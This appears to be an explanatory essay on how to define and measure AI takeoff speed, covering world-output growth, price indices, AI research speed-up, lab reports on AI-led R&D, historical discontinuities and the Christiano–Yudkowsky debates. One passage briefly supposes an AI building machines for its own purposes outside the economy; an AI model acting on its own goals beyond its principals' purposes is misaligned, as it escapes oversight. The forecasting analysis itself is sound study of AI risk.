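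Another quantity worth watching in the analogy is the multiplication factor, which can rise slowly towards 1 before there is any power to sell. The nearest equivalent in AI is how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Steady AI, sudden growth

World output can jump in the way *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes even if AI has no threshold and nobody holds it back. The growth figures would give little warning. For example, in an invented economy, AI output starts at $10 billion a year and quadruples every year, while everything else starts at $100 trillion and grows by 3% a year.

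| Year | AI output ($ trillion) | Other output ($ trillion) | Growth in world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 103 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 106 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 109 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 113 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 116 | 9.6% |
| 6 | 41 | 119 | 27% |
| 7 | 164 | 123 | 79% |
| 8 | 655 | 127 | 173% |

By the end of year 3, AI output has grown 64-fold, but world growth is less than half a percentage point above normal, which an economist could easily attribute to a good year. The first one-year doubling of world output starts about three months into year 7. This counts as a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion, even though AI output stayed on the same trend throughout.

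Whether this counts against the criterion depends on what someone wants to know. The AI column is the better guide to whether the outcome was predictable, because the pattern there is obvious from the start. But a government that reacts only to large changes in the economy would get its first clear signal in year 5, so for that government the takeoff is fast.

The reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, disputed how likely such a path is. He could easily imagine AI adding trillions of dollars of value well before superintelligence, either by listing possible applications or by extending current growth for another five to ten years. He suspected that most people who could not imagine a slow takeoff expected transformative AI in the 2020s, whereas he thought the 2030s more likely.

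### What a price index hides

Output figures also depend on the price index statisticians use to adjust for inflation. The simplest kind tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Suppose half of all spending goes on things AI can make cheaper, such as software and design, and half on things it can't, such as land. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the basket costs 55% of its old price, so the same money buys 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over 50% of its old price, and the same money buys just under 2.0 times as many. The further thousandfold improvement in half the economy adds only 10% to measured output. On this index, no improvement confined to that half could double measured output, whether over one year or four.

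Statistical agencies update their baskets, which can change the answer greatly. If people kept spending half their money on the cheaper goods, an index with continuously updated weights would show output rising about threefold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. But few people want 10,000 times as much software, so they would probably spend more of their money on land instead, which would bring the result back towards that of the fixed basket. How much growth the index leaves out therefore depends on what people buy when some things become almost free. The index would also miss anything that nobody sells, and Kokotajlo agreed with a reader that an AI building machines for its own purposes might not pay anyone.

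Christiano seems to have accepted that the accounting matters. In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he thought it fairly likely that takeoff will be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how much AI research is valued relative to other mental work. He thought it fair to value human mental work equally in every field. A more generous reading of his 2018 claim would use alien accountants' estimates of what Earth's assets will eventually be worth. On that reading, he thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely. No agency publishes such estimates, so relying on them gives up the main practical advantage of using output.

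### Profits as a warning

Christiano trusted world output as a measure mainly because people pay for useful things. In his 2018 essay, he argued that if somebody could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world, somebody else could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it. The owners of that earlier AI would have had six months of absurd profits. Investors would not pass up such profits, so AI should already be earning a great deal by the time it nears the dangerous level.

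Yudkowsky objected that inventions often have no predecessor that was nearly as profitable. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He allowed that a company might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months before the end of the world, but he said this would not double world output. He was right that one very profitable product would fall far short of that. A product that earned $500 billion a year would be one of the most successful in history, yet it would add only about 0.5% to a $100 trillion economy. Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect profitable AI before dangerous AI, but doubling world output in four years would take profits many times larger than $500 billion a year.

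World output still has practical advantages over Kokotajlo's conditions. Statistical agencies publish it for reasons unrelated to AI, and people who disagree about everything else can use the same figure. An AI company would struggle to manipulate that figure, and the record is long enough to compare a forecast with earlier centuries.

AI companies' revenue has some of these merits and moves much sooner. A defender of slow takeoff proposed this measure in a 2023 forum discussion. On the slow view, general AI systems should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, their revenue should stop lower, say between $10 million and $10 trillion. If it is equally likely to stop within each of the six factors of ten in that range, it has a two-thirds chance of passing $1 billion, roughly the estimate for 2023. On the slow view, that is nearly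 certain, so reaching $1 billion favours the slow view by 3 to 2. Reaching $100 billion would favour it by 3 to 1.

Another participant, who expected a fast takeoff, rejected the calculation. This critic argued that a belief in fast takeoff doesn't have to imply any forecast for the revenue of today's systems, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't imply a half-life for tritium. The defender replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff is predicting that earlier systems won't transform the world, and must therefore expect those systems' revenue to stop growing at some point. The critic thought earlier systems might level off after having about as much impact as the internet or the car.

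The defender also saw a weakness in revenue, because it depends on which transactions happen inside a firm. A company that keeps its best AI for its own research may sell very little of it, so the cost of running the systems might be a more robust measure.

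## Can takeoff speed be measured by progress in AI research instead?

Several forecasters have defined takeoff by what AI can do, or by how much it speeds up AI research. Both should change before world output does, but they are much harder to observe.

### From 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures takeoff mainly by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, this includes diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by the share of total 2020 pay that people earned doing it. Someone on $40 an hour who spends two hours a day on email adds $80 a day to the pay counted for email.

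AI can "readily" perform a task if the necessary changes to software and working practices would be profitable and would take less than a year. To automate the task, AI must also be able to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day but the available chips can run only enough AI to write 100 million, AI can perform the task but not automate it.

In Davidson's model, AI's abilities depend on effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The model starts from an estimate that AI able to do every cognitive task would take about 10^35 operations to train with the methods of the time, when the largest systems took about 10^24. Davidson guessed that the 20% system would need 10 to 10^9 times less, most likely about 10^4 times less. The model then simulates how fast effective compute grows as investment rises and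 AI takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms. It also limits how far AI labour can make up for steps that still need people or machinery.

If effective compute grew tenfold every year, AI would take four years to cross a 10,000-fold gap. AI's help with research shortens this, and Davidson's central estimate was about three years, with full automation around 2043. The feedback can become very strong towards the end. In one sample calculation, 20,000 researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, or 40,000 researcher-years. If a doubling is 100 times harder by the time AI can do all the work, it takes four million researcher-years. A hundred million AI systems, each as productive as a researcher, would finish in a few weeks if they could divide the work freely.

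The size of the gap is the step most open to dispute, because it is close to what the two sides disagree about. Someone who expects a threshold like the one in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile would not accept that ability rises smoothly with effective compute. The definition would also be hard to use in a bet. Davidson admitted that most of the quantities in it are not straightforward to measure. It was unclear even in 2023 whether AI had already passed 20%, so the start of takeoff is as hard to date under this definition as under Bostrom's classes.

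### How smooth acceleration can end abruptly

AI research speed-up is how many times faster AI research advances with AI's help than without it. At a speed-up of 1.5, a laboratory achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half.

Christiano used this idea in 2021 to explain what he expected before any FOOM. He told Yudkowsky that AI would at some point make the whole field twice as fast. Doubling the speed again might take another six months, then three months, and so on. Later in the conversation, he gave the series as 12, 6 and 3 months.

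| Months since the start | Research speed | Length of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2× | 12 months |
| 18 | 4× | 6 months |
| 21 | 8× | 3 months |
| 22.5 | 16× | 6 weeks |
| 23.25 | 32× | 3 weeks |

The doublings add up to 12 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 24 months. If the speed rises smoothly, it equals 24/(24 − *t*) after *t* months, which grows without limit as *t* approaches 24. Real research would hit some physical limit first. Even so, research takes the whole first year to become twice as fast, and someone who checked once a year would see a speed of 2× at the first check and the end of the series at the second.

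The series of doublings ends only if research progress keeps speeding up research by enough. On this curve, each doubling requires the same amount of progress, equal to about 16.6 months of research at the original pace. If each doubling instead required twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling would take 12 months and the series would never end. If each required one and a half times as much, the doublings would take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, for a total of four years.

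Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so its first doublings should take roughly a year. Yudkowsky asked whether "the entire field" included journal editors, since one slow human gatekeeper could then keep the condition from ever being met. Christiano replied that he meant the field's total output, including the effect of any real bottlenecks, and that he would be wrong if that output never doubled.

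Later forecasters have tied milestones to the same quantity. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives an AI research speed-up of about 5 times for a "superhuman coder", which matches the best engineers at any coding task but is faster and cheaper. The speed-up is about 25 times for a "superhuman AI researcher" and about 250 times for a "superintelligent AI researcher". In December 2025 the group pushed back its forecast for full automation of coding by about three years, mainly because it expected less help from AI before that point.

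In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated how much AI software research would speed up once AI could do all of it. They gave about a 60% chance that one year would bring more than three years of progress at the old pace, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten. Christiano's series would fall between those two thresholds, since research in it advances by about five and a half years' worth between months 12 and 23.25.

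### What goes on the vertical axis?

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research. Christiano asked whether they could at least compare the AI systems of 2021 with those of 2022 and talk about a rate of progress. Yudkowsky answered "obviously not" and asked what the Y-axis would be on a graph of that progress. He had a rough feeling that something had moved faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but he could not say what. The objection is serious because "twice as fast" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a unit of progress.

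Christiano first suggested measuring the computing power needed to reach a fixed result. If that amount halves every year and later every six months, progress has doubled in speed. Yudkowsky thought this would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important. It covers only tasks that AI can already do with enough computing power, whereas he was worried about abilities that no earlier system had.

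Christiano also suggested holding spending fixed and tracking either the quality of the results or the revenue. For Go, he proposed Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses. Yudkowsky wondered whether Elo still measures the same thing among a few programs far above human level, and Christiano agreed that it was extremely problematic there. Christiano suspected the hard part was combining many tasks into one measure that anybody cared about.

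Capability indices are meant to track AI progress by putting scores from many tests on one scale. But their units are arbitrary, so an apparent acceleration may only mean that points are easier to gain near the top.

Task length has a more natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a range of tasks, then measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) explains that this puts very weak and very strong systems on the same graph, which no single test can do because models soon reach the top score. The length used to double every seven months, but by June 2026 it was doubling about every four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

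Even with these figures, the size of the acceleration depends on how progress is measured. AI that starts with one-hour tasks reaches 3.3-hour tasks after a year at the old pace and eight-hour tasks at the new one. That is 1.75 times as fast counted in doublings, but about three times as fast counted in hours added. Improvement in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, sped up by yet another amount in 2026.

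### The share of work that AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on a related but different quantity, the share of AI research and development that AI itself performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) presents this share as something the public needs to know. The company estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that "leads" is the fourth of five levels of AI involvement on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At that level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least at the third level, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous.

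Google DeepMind reported a month later that AI wrote over 75% of its production code but that it had found no significant overall acceleration of research. People still had to work on about 88% of code changes. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, the company's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a modest speed-up remains possible. DeepMind also relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

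The two companies' figures are compatible, because AI can do a large share of the work and still speed up the whole only a little. Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. The whole then goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast.

| Share of work AI speeds up | Speed on that share | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2× | 1.15× |
| 26% | Unlimited | 1.35× |
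| 50% | 8× | 1.8× |
| 50% | Unlimited | 2× |
| 90% | 2× | 1.8× |
| 90% | 8× | 4.7× |

If Claude had done its 26% share of the work instantly and changed nothing else, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's real speed-up could be higher, because AI can also help with work it doesn't lead. A 90% share could go with almost any speed-up, depending on how much faster each step becomes.

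OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates the inputs to research, the process and the resulting models. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. But in a breakdown by type of task, they succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. With differences that large, the tasks AI does badly could easily become the bottleneck.

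### From faster coding to faster research

The calculation above assumes that people cannot make up for a slow step by doing more of a fast one. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, tested this against a figure from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If they had previously spent half their time coding, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only have doubled the amount of code, because it would have freed only the half of their time spent coding. An eightfold rise rules out this strict bottleneck, provided a line of code is worth as much as before.

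Kwa preferred a standard economic formula in which research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times the code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. But research also needs computing power for experiments. To account for this, Kwa used a rule of thumb from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, that raises the gain in labour productivity to the power 0.55. Research then goes 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast overall.

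The answer depends heavily on the quality of the code. In a METR trial, developers wrote, by a rough estimate, 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same applied at Anthropic, useful code would have increased only 4.4-fold, researchers would be 2.1 times as productive, and research overall would go about 1.5 times as fast.

People's own estimates of their productivity are a poor substitute. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks had taken 19% longer. METR (2026) later estimated that tasks took some of the same programmers 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no gain. The true gain may be larger, because programmers dropped out or withheld tasks for which they particularly wanted AI. In a separate survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable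 in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

Estimates for individual companies differ even more. In spring 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up about 1.6 times, while the median answer in Anthropic's staff survey was 4 times. Anthropic said doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed. If that means a gain of 40 times instead of 4, the power in Greenblatt's rule would have to be about 0.19 instead of 0.55.

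Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the current productivity gain as an unusually tractable crux. Its author would expect advanced AI much sooner if the gain were much higher than expected, and guessed that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the gain were lower than they thought. That makes research speed, if someone can measure it, a better subject for a forecast than world output.

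### Which measures could an outsider check?

METR came closest to measuring takeoff speed this way in autumn 2026, when Anthropic gave it access to internal data for 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* schedule.

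An AI research speed-up compares the pace of research with and without AI, so a doubling of the pace over time is not quite a speed-up of 2. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Without that 80%, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so the speed-up from AI was about 2/1.2, or 1.7. This estimate leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

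Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Greenblatt's rule converts that to an overall speedup of 3.9 times, while raising 12 to the power of 0.19 gives 1.6 times. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. They still know more than they would have without METR. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. Anthropic says it plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company.

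The share of work led by AI is harder still to verify. Anthropic derived its figure from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. Another laboratory could reach a different percentage just by dividing its work into different tasks.

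Task length and test scores are the best candidates for a public bet, because anyone with access to a released model can repeat the measurement. Outsiders can also check the computing power needed for a fixed result when developers publish their methods. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush have tried counting discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms from public records, but most of these counts measure what AI does for fields other than AI research.

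Public measures miss unreleased models. METR's estimate included internal models, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier company estimate that left out the newest models was 1.7 instead of 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, in spring 2026, and otherwise kept the same pace.

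That delay would matter a lot if progress followed Christiano's series. Suppose research speed doubled over the year to October 2026. If the next doublings took six months, three months and so on, the series would end in October 2027. If each took a year, research speed in October 2027 would be four times the original. In that month, an outsider who saw results six months late would see 4× the original speed on the first path and 2.8× on the second. With a margin of error as wide as METR's, those would be hard to tell apart.

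## How is a "discontinuity" in technology measured?

Katja Grace and colleagues measure the size of a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the extrapolated trend the progress came. They developed this measure for AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a survey of technological history.

### Counting years of progress

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a simple example. A metric has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 when last measured, five years ago. An invention then raises it to 800. Those 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. The trend predicted five years' worth of that progress, so the discontinuity is the remaining 95 years.

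The size of a discontinuity depends on the curve fitted to past progress. Suppose the metric had taken 250 years to climb from 100 to 600. A straight line between those points rises by two units a year, as in the example. An exponential curve through the same points grows by about 0.72% a year. At that rate, going from 600 to 800 would take 40 years, so the discontinuity would be 35 years instead of 95. For larger jumps, the difference between the two results is much greater.

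| New level after five years | Years ahead of a linear trend | Years ahead of an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 95 | 35 |
| 1,200 | 295 | 92 |
| 6,000 | 2,695 | 316 |

The researchers chose the curve by judgement. They treated a trend as linear unless it bent upward, favoured an exponential when in doubt, and seldom looked for a better fit. After one surprising result they kept the old trend, but after two in a row they usually started a new one. They also subtracted the years that had passed, so a metric that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once shows no discontinuity.

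A jump of at least 100 years counted as "large", and one of 10 to 100 years as "moderate". A jump was "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. The robustness test matters because a new data point will often miss any line drawn through a few scattered ones.

### What the historical survey found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Only 14 of the large jumps were also robust, and these came from ten events, including the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first intercontinental missile and a 1987 superconductor.

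The atomic bomb is one of the clearest cases. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The rounded figures here give about 5,600 years on an exponential trend and three million on a linear one, but the bomb is a clear break from both. The choice of metric matters more than the choice of trend. Nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper, so there may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness.

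How large a discontinuity the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, represents depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on Royal Navy ships. But those ships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential and approaches infinity at a fixed date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

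About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. That share overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain them. They collected around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress by asking friends, readers and social media, offering a bounty, and searching for images of abrupt-looking graphs, then studied the cases for which they could find data. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common large jumps are in similar technologies.

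Two of the trends came from AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was accuracy at labelling images, which improved sharply in 2012 with AlexNet, the system that set off the boom in deep learning. The data for image labelling went back only two years before AlexNet.

The ten-year threshold is also very hard to meet in a field that moves as quickly as AI. At the old pace of one doubling in task length every seven months, ten years of progress is a 145,000-fold increase. A system that suddenly handled tasks a thousand times longer than its predecessor could would be less than six years ahead of the trend, so it would not count as even a moderate discontinuity. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weak evidence against AI changing abruptly enough to matter.

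### Continuous does not mean gradual

People who expect AI to follow its earlier trends have often called this a "continuous takeoff". In mathematics, a curve is continuous if it has no gaps, however steep it is. An AI that became a thousand times more capable in a few hours, passing through every level in between, would trace a continuous curve, but hardly anyone would call its progress gradual.

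The mathematical sense also misclassifies ordinary progress as discontinuous. The best AI on sale improves in steps, one for each new release, so a graph of its performance jumps at every release. If the steps are small and regular, progress is gradual even though it isn't continuous.

For these reasons, the people who defined continuous takeoff did so by reversing Grace's idea of a discontinuity. A takeoff is continuous if AI develops roughly as people would have expected from extrapolating earlier progress. This ties the word to whether someone who watched the trend would have been ready, which has practical consequences. Critics still thought "gradual" or "incremental" would have been clearer.

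The definition also has a weakness, because its result can depend on how much history a forecaster extrapolates from. Progress was much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so anyone who extrapolated from the 1700s without foreseeing the Industrial Revolution would have been badly wrong. By that standard the Industrial Revolution was discontinuous, although it passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. A forecaster who extrapolated from several earlier accelerations instead of one century might have called it continuous.

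### Do bridges and ships tell us anything about AI?

In 2021, Yudkowsky argued about the survey with several people, including the researchers Carl Shulman and Ajeya Cotra. He denied that bridge lengths or atomic weapons were relevant. In his view, whether some undiscovered algorithm can do science as well as a person on affordable computers is a fact about computation, and smoother progress in shipbuilding would not change it. He compared the survey to trying to forecast the effect of human intelligence at the dawn of humanity by measuring how much earlier adaptations had helped animals survive in the cold.

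Shulman thought the survey did offer relevant evidence about how ideas are distributed. When thousands or millions of people work on a technology, progress mostly comes from many small contributions that average out. He already expected AI to accelerate wildly once it sped up its own development. He thought a huge leap from a single algorithm at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle", and he gave it a correspondingly low probability. Cotra asked, more simply, how often somebody finds one idea that beats the existing methods by a wide margin when people spend heavily on improving something. For this comparison, AI needs to resemble bridges only in that people are trying hard to improve it.

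The survey supports Cotra to some extent. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely they tracked what people wanted from a technology. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The six trends in how well products did their main job averaged 0.3, and none of those jumps was large. The *Great Eastern* fits this pattern, since its owners apparently never filled its holds and it ran at a loss for years. But six trends is a small sample, and the researchers did not record spending on each one. The atomic bomb is also some evidence against the view that money makes progress smooth, since the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and produced one of the largest jumps in the survey.

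Yudkowsky and Cotra also disagreed about the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Yudkowsky thought that nobody in 1903 could have predicted it from trends in the travel industry. It flew when earlier machines hadn't, and he expected the arrival of AI with general human-level ability to be an event of this kind. Cotra replied that the first aeroplane had little immediate effect on travel, and large effects came only after decades of investment. She said that Christiano thought AI's equivalent of the first flight had already happened, with something like AlexNet.

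The record for crossing the Atlantic partly supports both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range after 1903, but none could set a transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record jumped because aeroplanes had passed a threshold in range, much as Yudkowsky expects AI to pass some threshold that sales figures don't reveal. But someone who tracked the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump, and Christiano expects people to be tracking the equivalent quantities in AI.

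### EfficientZero

In November 2021, Yudkowsky offered Christiano an example from AI. EfficientZero was a new system that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to AI at the time.

Yudkowsky and Christiano first had to settle on a metric. EfficientZero's average score, relative to human players, was about 2.7 times the previous best. Yudkowsky considered that ratio meaningless and asked how many frames an earlier system would need to play as well. Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit. One outside estimate was that an improved version of MuZero, the DeepMind system EfficientZero was based on, would need about four times as many frames.

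Christiano guessed that efficiency on this task had improved about fourfold two years before and twofold the year before. If so, it had been doubling every eight months, and EfficientZero's fourfold gain was worth 16 months of progress in 12, a discontinuity of four months. If the trend is based on only the most recent year, the discontinuity is 12 months. A tenfold gain would have been about 15 months ahead of the two-year trend. Christiano also pointed out that MuZero had never held the record for learning from so few frames. A small academic group held it in late 2020, and EfficientZero's gain would be smaller if measured against that group's system.

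Christiano cared even more about how much effort others had put into the task. He expects smooth progress where many people are trying hard, and he thought very few were trying to get AI to learn Atari games in two hours, which had almost no economic value. If DeepMind had recently put in as much effort as the new project and failed, he would have given a jump like this only a 10–20% chance.

Yudkowsky worried that this let Christiano explain away any counterexample. He argued that if a neglected area of AI could leap ahead in 2021, the work that leads to world-changing AI might also come from a neglected area. Christiano accepted that his view depended on this not happening. He expected any line of research close to transformative AI to receive more investment than language models did in 2021, and said that a big application built on a clever insight in an uncrowded field would count against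 his view. For example, he would have been really surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to be crucial to practical robotics.

Christiano's answer turned a dispute over one paper into a claim that people can check if they agree on how crowded a field was *before* the breakthrough. He also insisted on counting the projects that produced no leap. A forecaster who gives each of ten projects a 10% chance of a leap should expect about one leap, so citing it without mentioning the other nine projects proves little. This is one reason Cotra preferred to bet on a basket of benchmarks.

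### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

The most striking recent candidate for a break in trend is in pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before later training teaches it to reason at length or follow instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported that loss on a sample of the company's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. By the time it had fallen to about 0.76, the company's models were producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

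Cotra, by now at METR, worked with Denain and Cunningham on *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), which fitted two straight lines to these figures for the 13 models, with a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

This is a change in slope. Loss began to fall faster and kept doing so, whereas a jump in level would have been a sudden drop followed by a return to the old pace. With so few models after the bend, though, the data cannot rule out a small jump as well.

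On the second line, loss fell by 0.117 in the nine months to November. At the old rate that would have taken 5.3 years, so by then OpenAI was about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend. But AI Impacts' method compares each new point with the one before. If a new model had arrived every two months, each would have been only about a year ahead, and after two of them the researchers would probably have started measuring against a new trend. The method therefore might not count a sevenfold acceleration as a discontinuity.

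The size of the lead also depends heavily on the starting trend. Loss was 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.902 for o3, both released in early 2025, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Earlier trend | Fall in loss per year | Lead by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's line, 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 4.6 years |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.017 | 6 years |
| GPT-4 to o3 | 0.004 | About 30 years |

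The last figure is very rough because it rests on a difference of less than 0.01. Some of the early flatness may also be an artefact. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures aren't corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models split text into pieces. If the new pieces were longer, each would have been harder to predict, which would hide some real progress and make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

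Other measures of AI progress change pace at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, when loss was barely changing. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. A separate Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, finds that these models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast, so level and slope can change together.

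Loss doesn't reflect most of that progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which loss broke its trend in 2026 while two capability indices did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer written answer.

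Even two breaks in the same index may not mean that progress is continuing to accelerate. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in late 2026 that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps because they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, and the frontier as a whole did not become four times as fast.

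Someone with Christiano's expectations could point out that the fall in loss was spread over several models and that anyone with the data could have watched it happen. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, which is how Christiano expects progress to speed up in a well-funded field. But an extrapolation made in January 2026 would have been wrong about the next nine months by a factor of seven. By the definition of continuous takeoff given above, this was a departure from trend even though the curve has no gap.

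Someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectations would care more about what the models could suddenly do. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on the graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI likewise expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. If the second line continued from 0.76, loss would reach 0.70 in less than five months. People could forecast that date to within weeks without knowing what the model would be able to do.

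## Why did Christiano and Yudkowsky find so little to bet on?

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the autumn of 2021 looking for something to bet on but found little. They talked in an online chat with Cotra and several others, and later published the transcripts. Christiano wanted bets because Yudkowsky kept saying that events such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at Go in 2016, surprised people like Christiano. Christiano argued that if this was true, Yudkowsky should be able to out-predict him on something. He offered to bet on almost any AI question Yudkowsky chose. They ended with opposing forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad and an unfinished idea for a bet on economic growth before a catastrophe.

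### Coding assistants and Nvidia

Christiano thought income was the only general way to tell whether a technology was a big deal, so when he and Yudkowsky first tried to find a bet, on 14 September, they discussed Codex, OpenAI's recently released system for writing code. Christiano guessed that its income would climb quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He said he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast.

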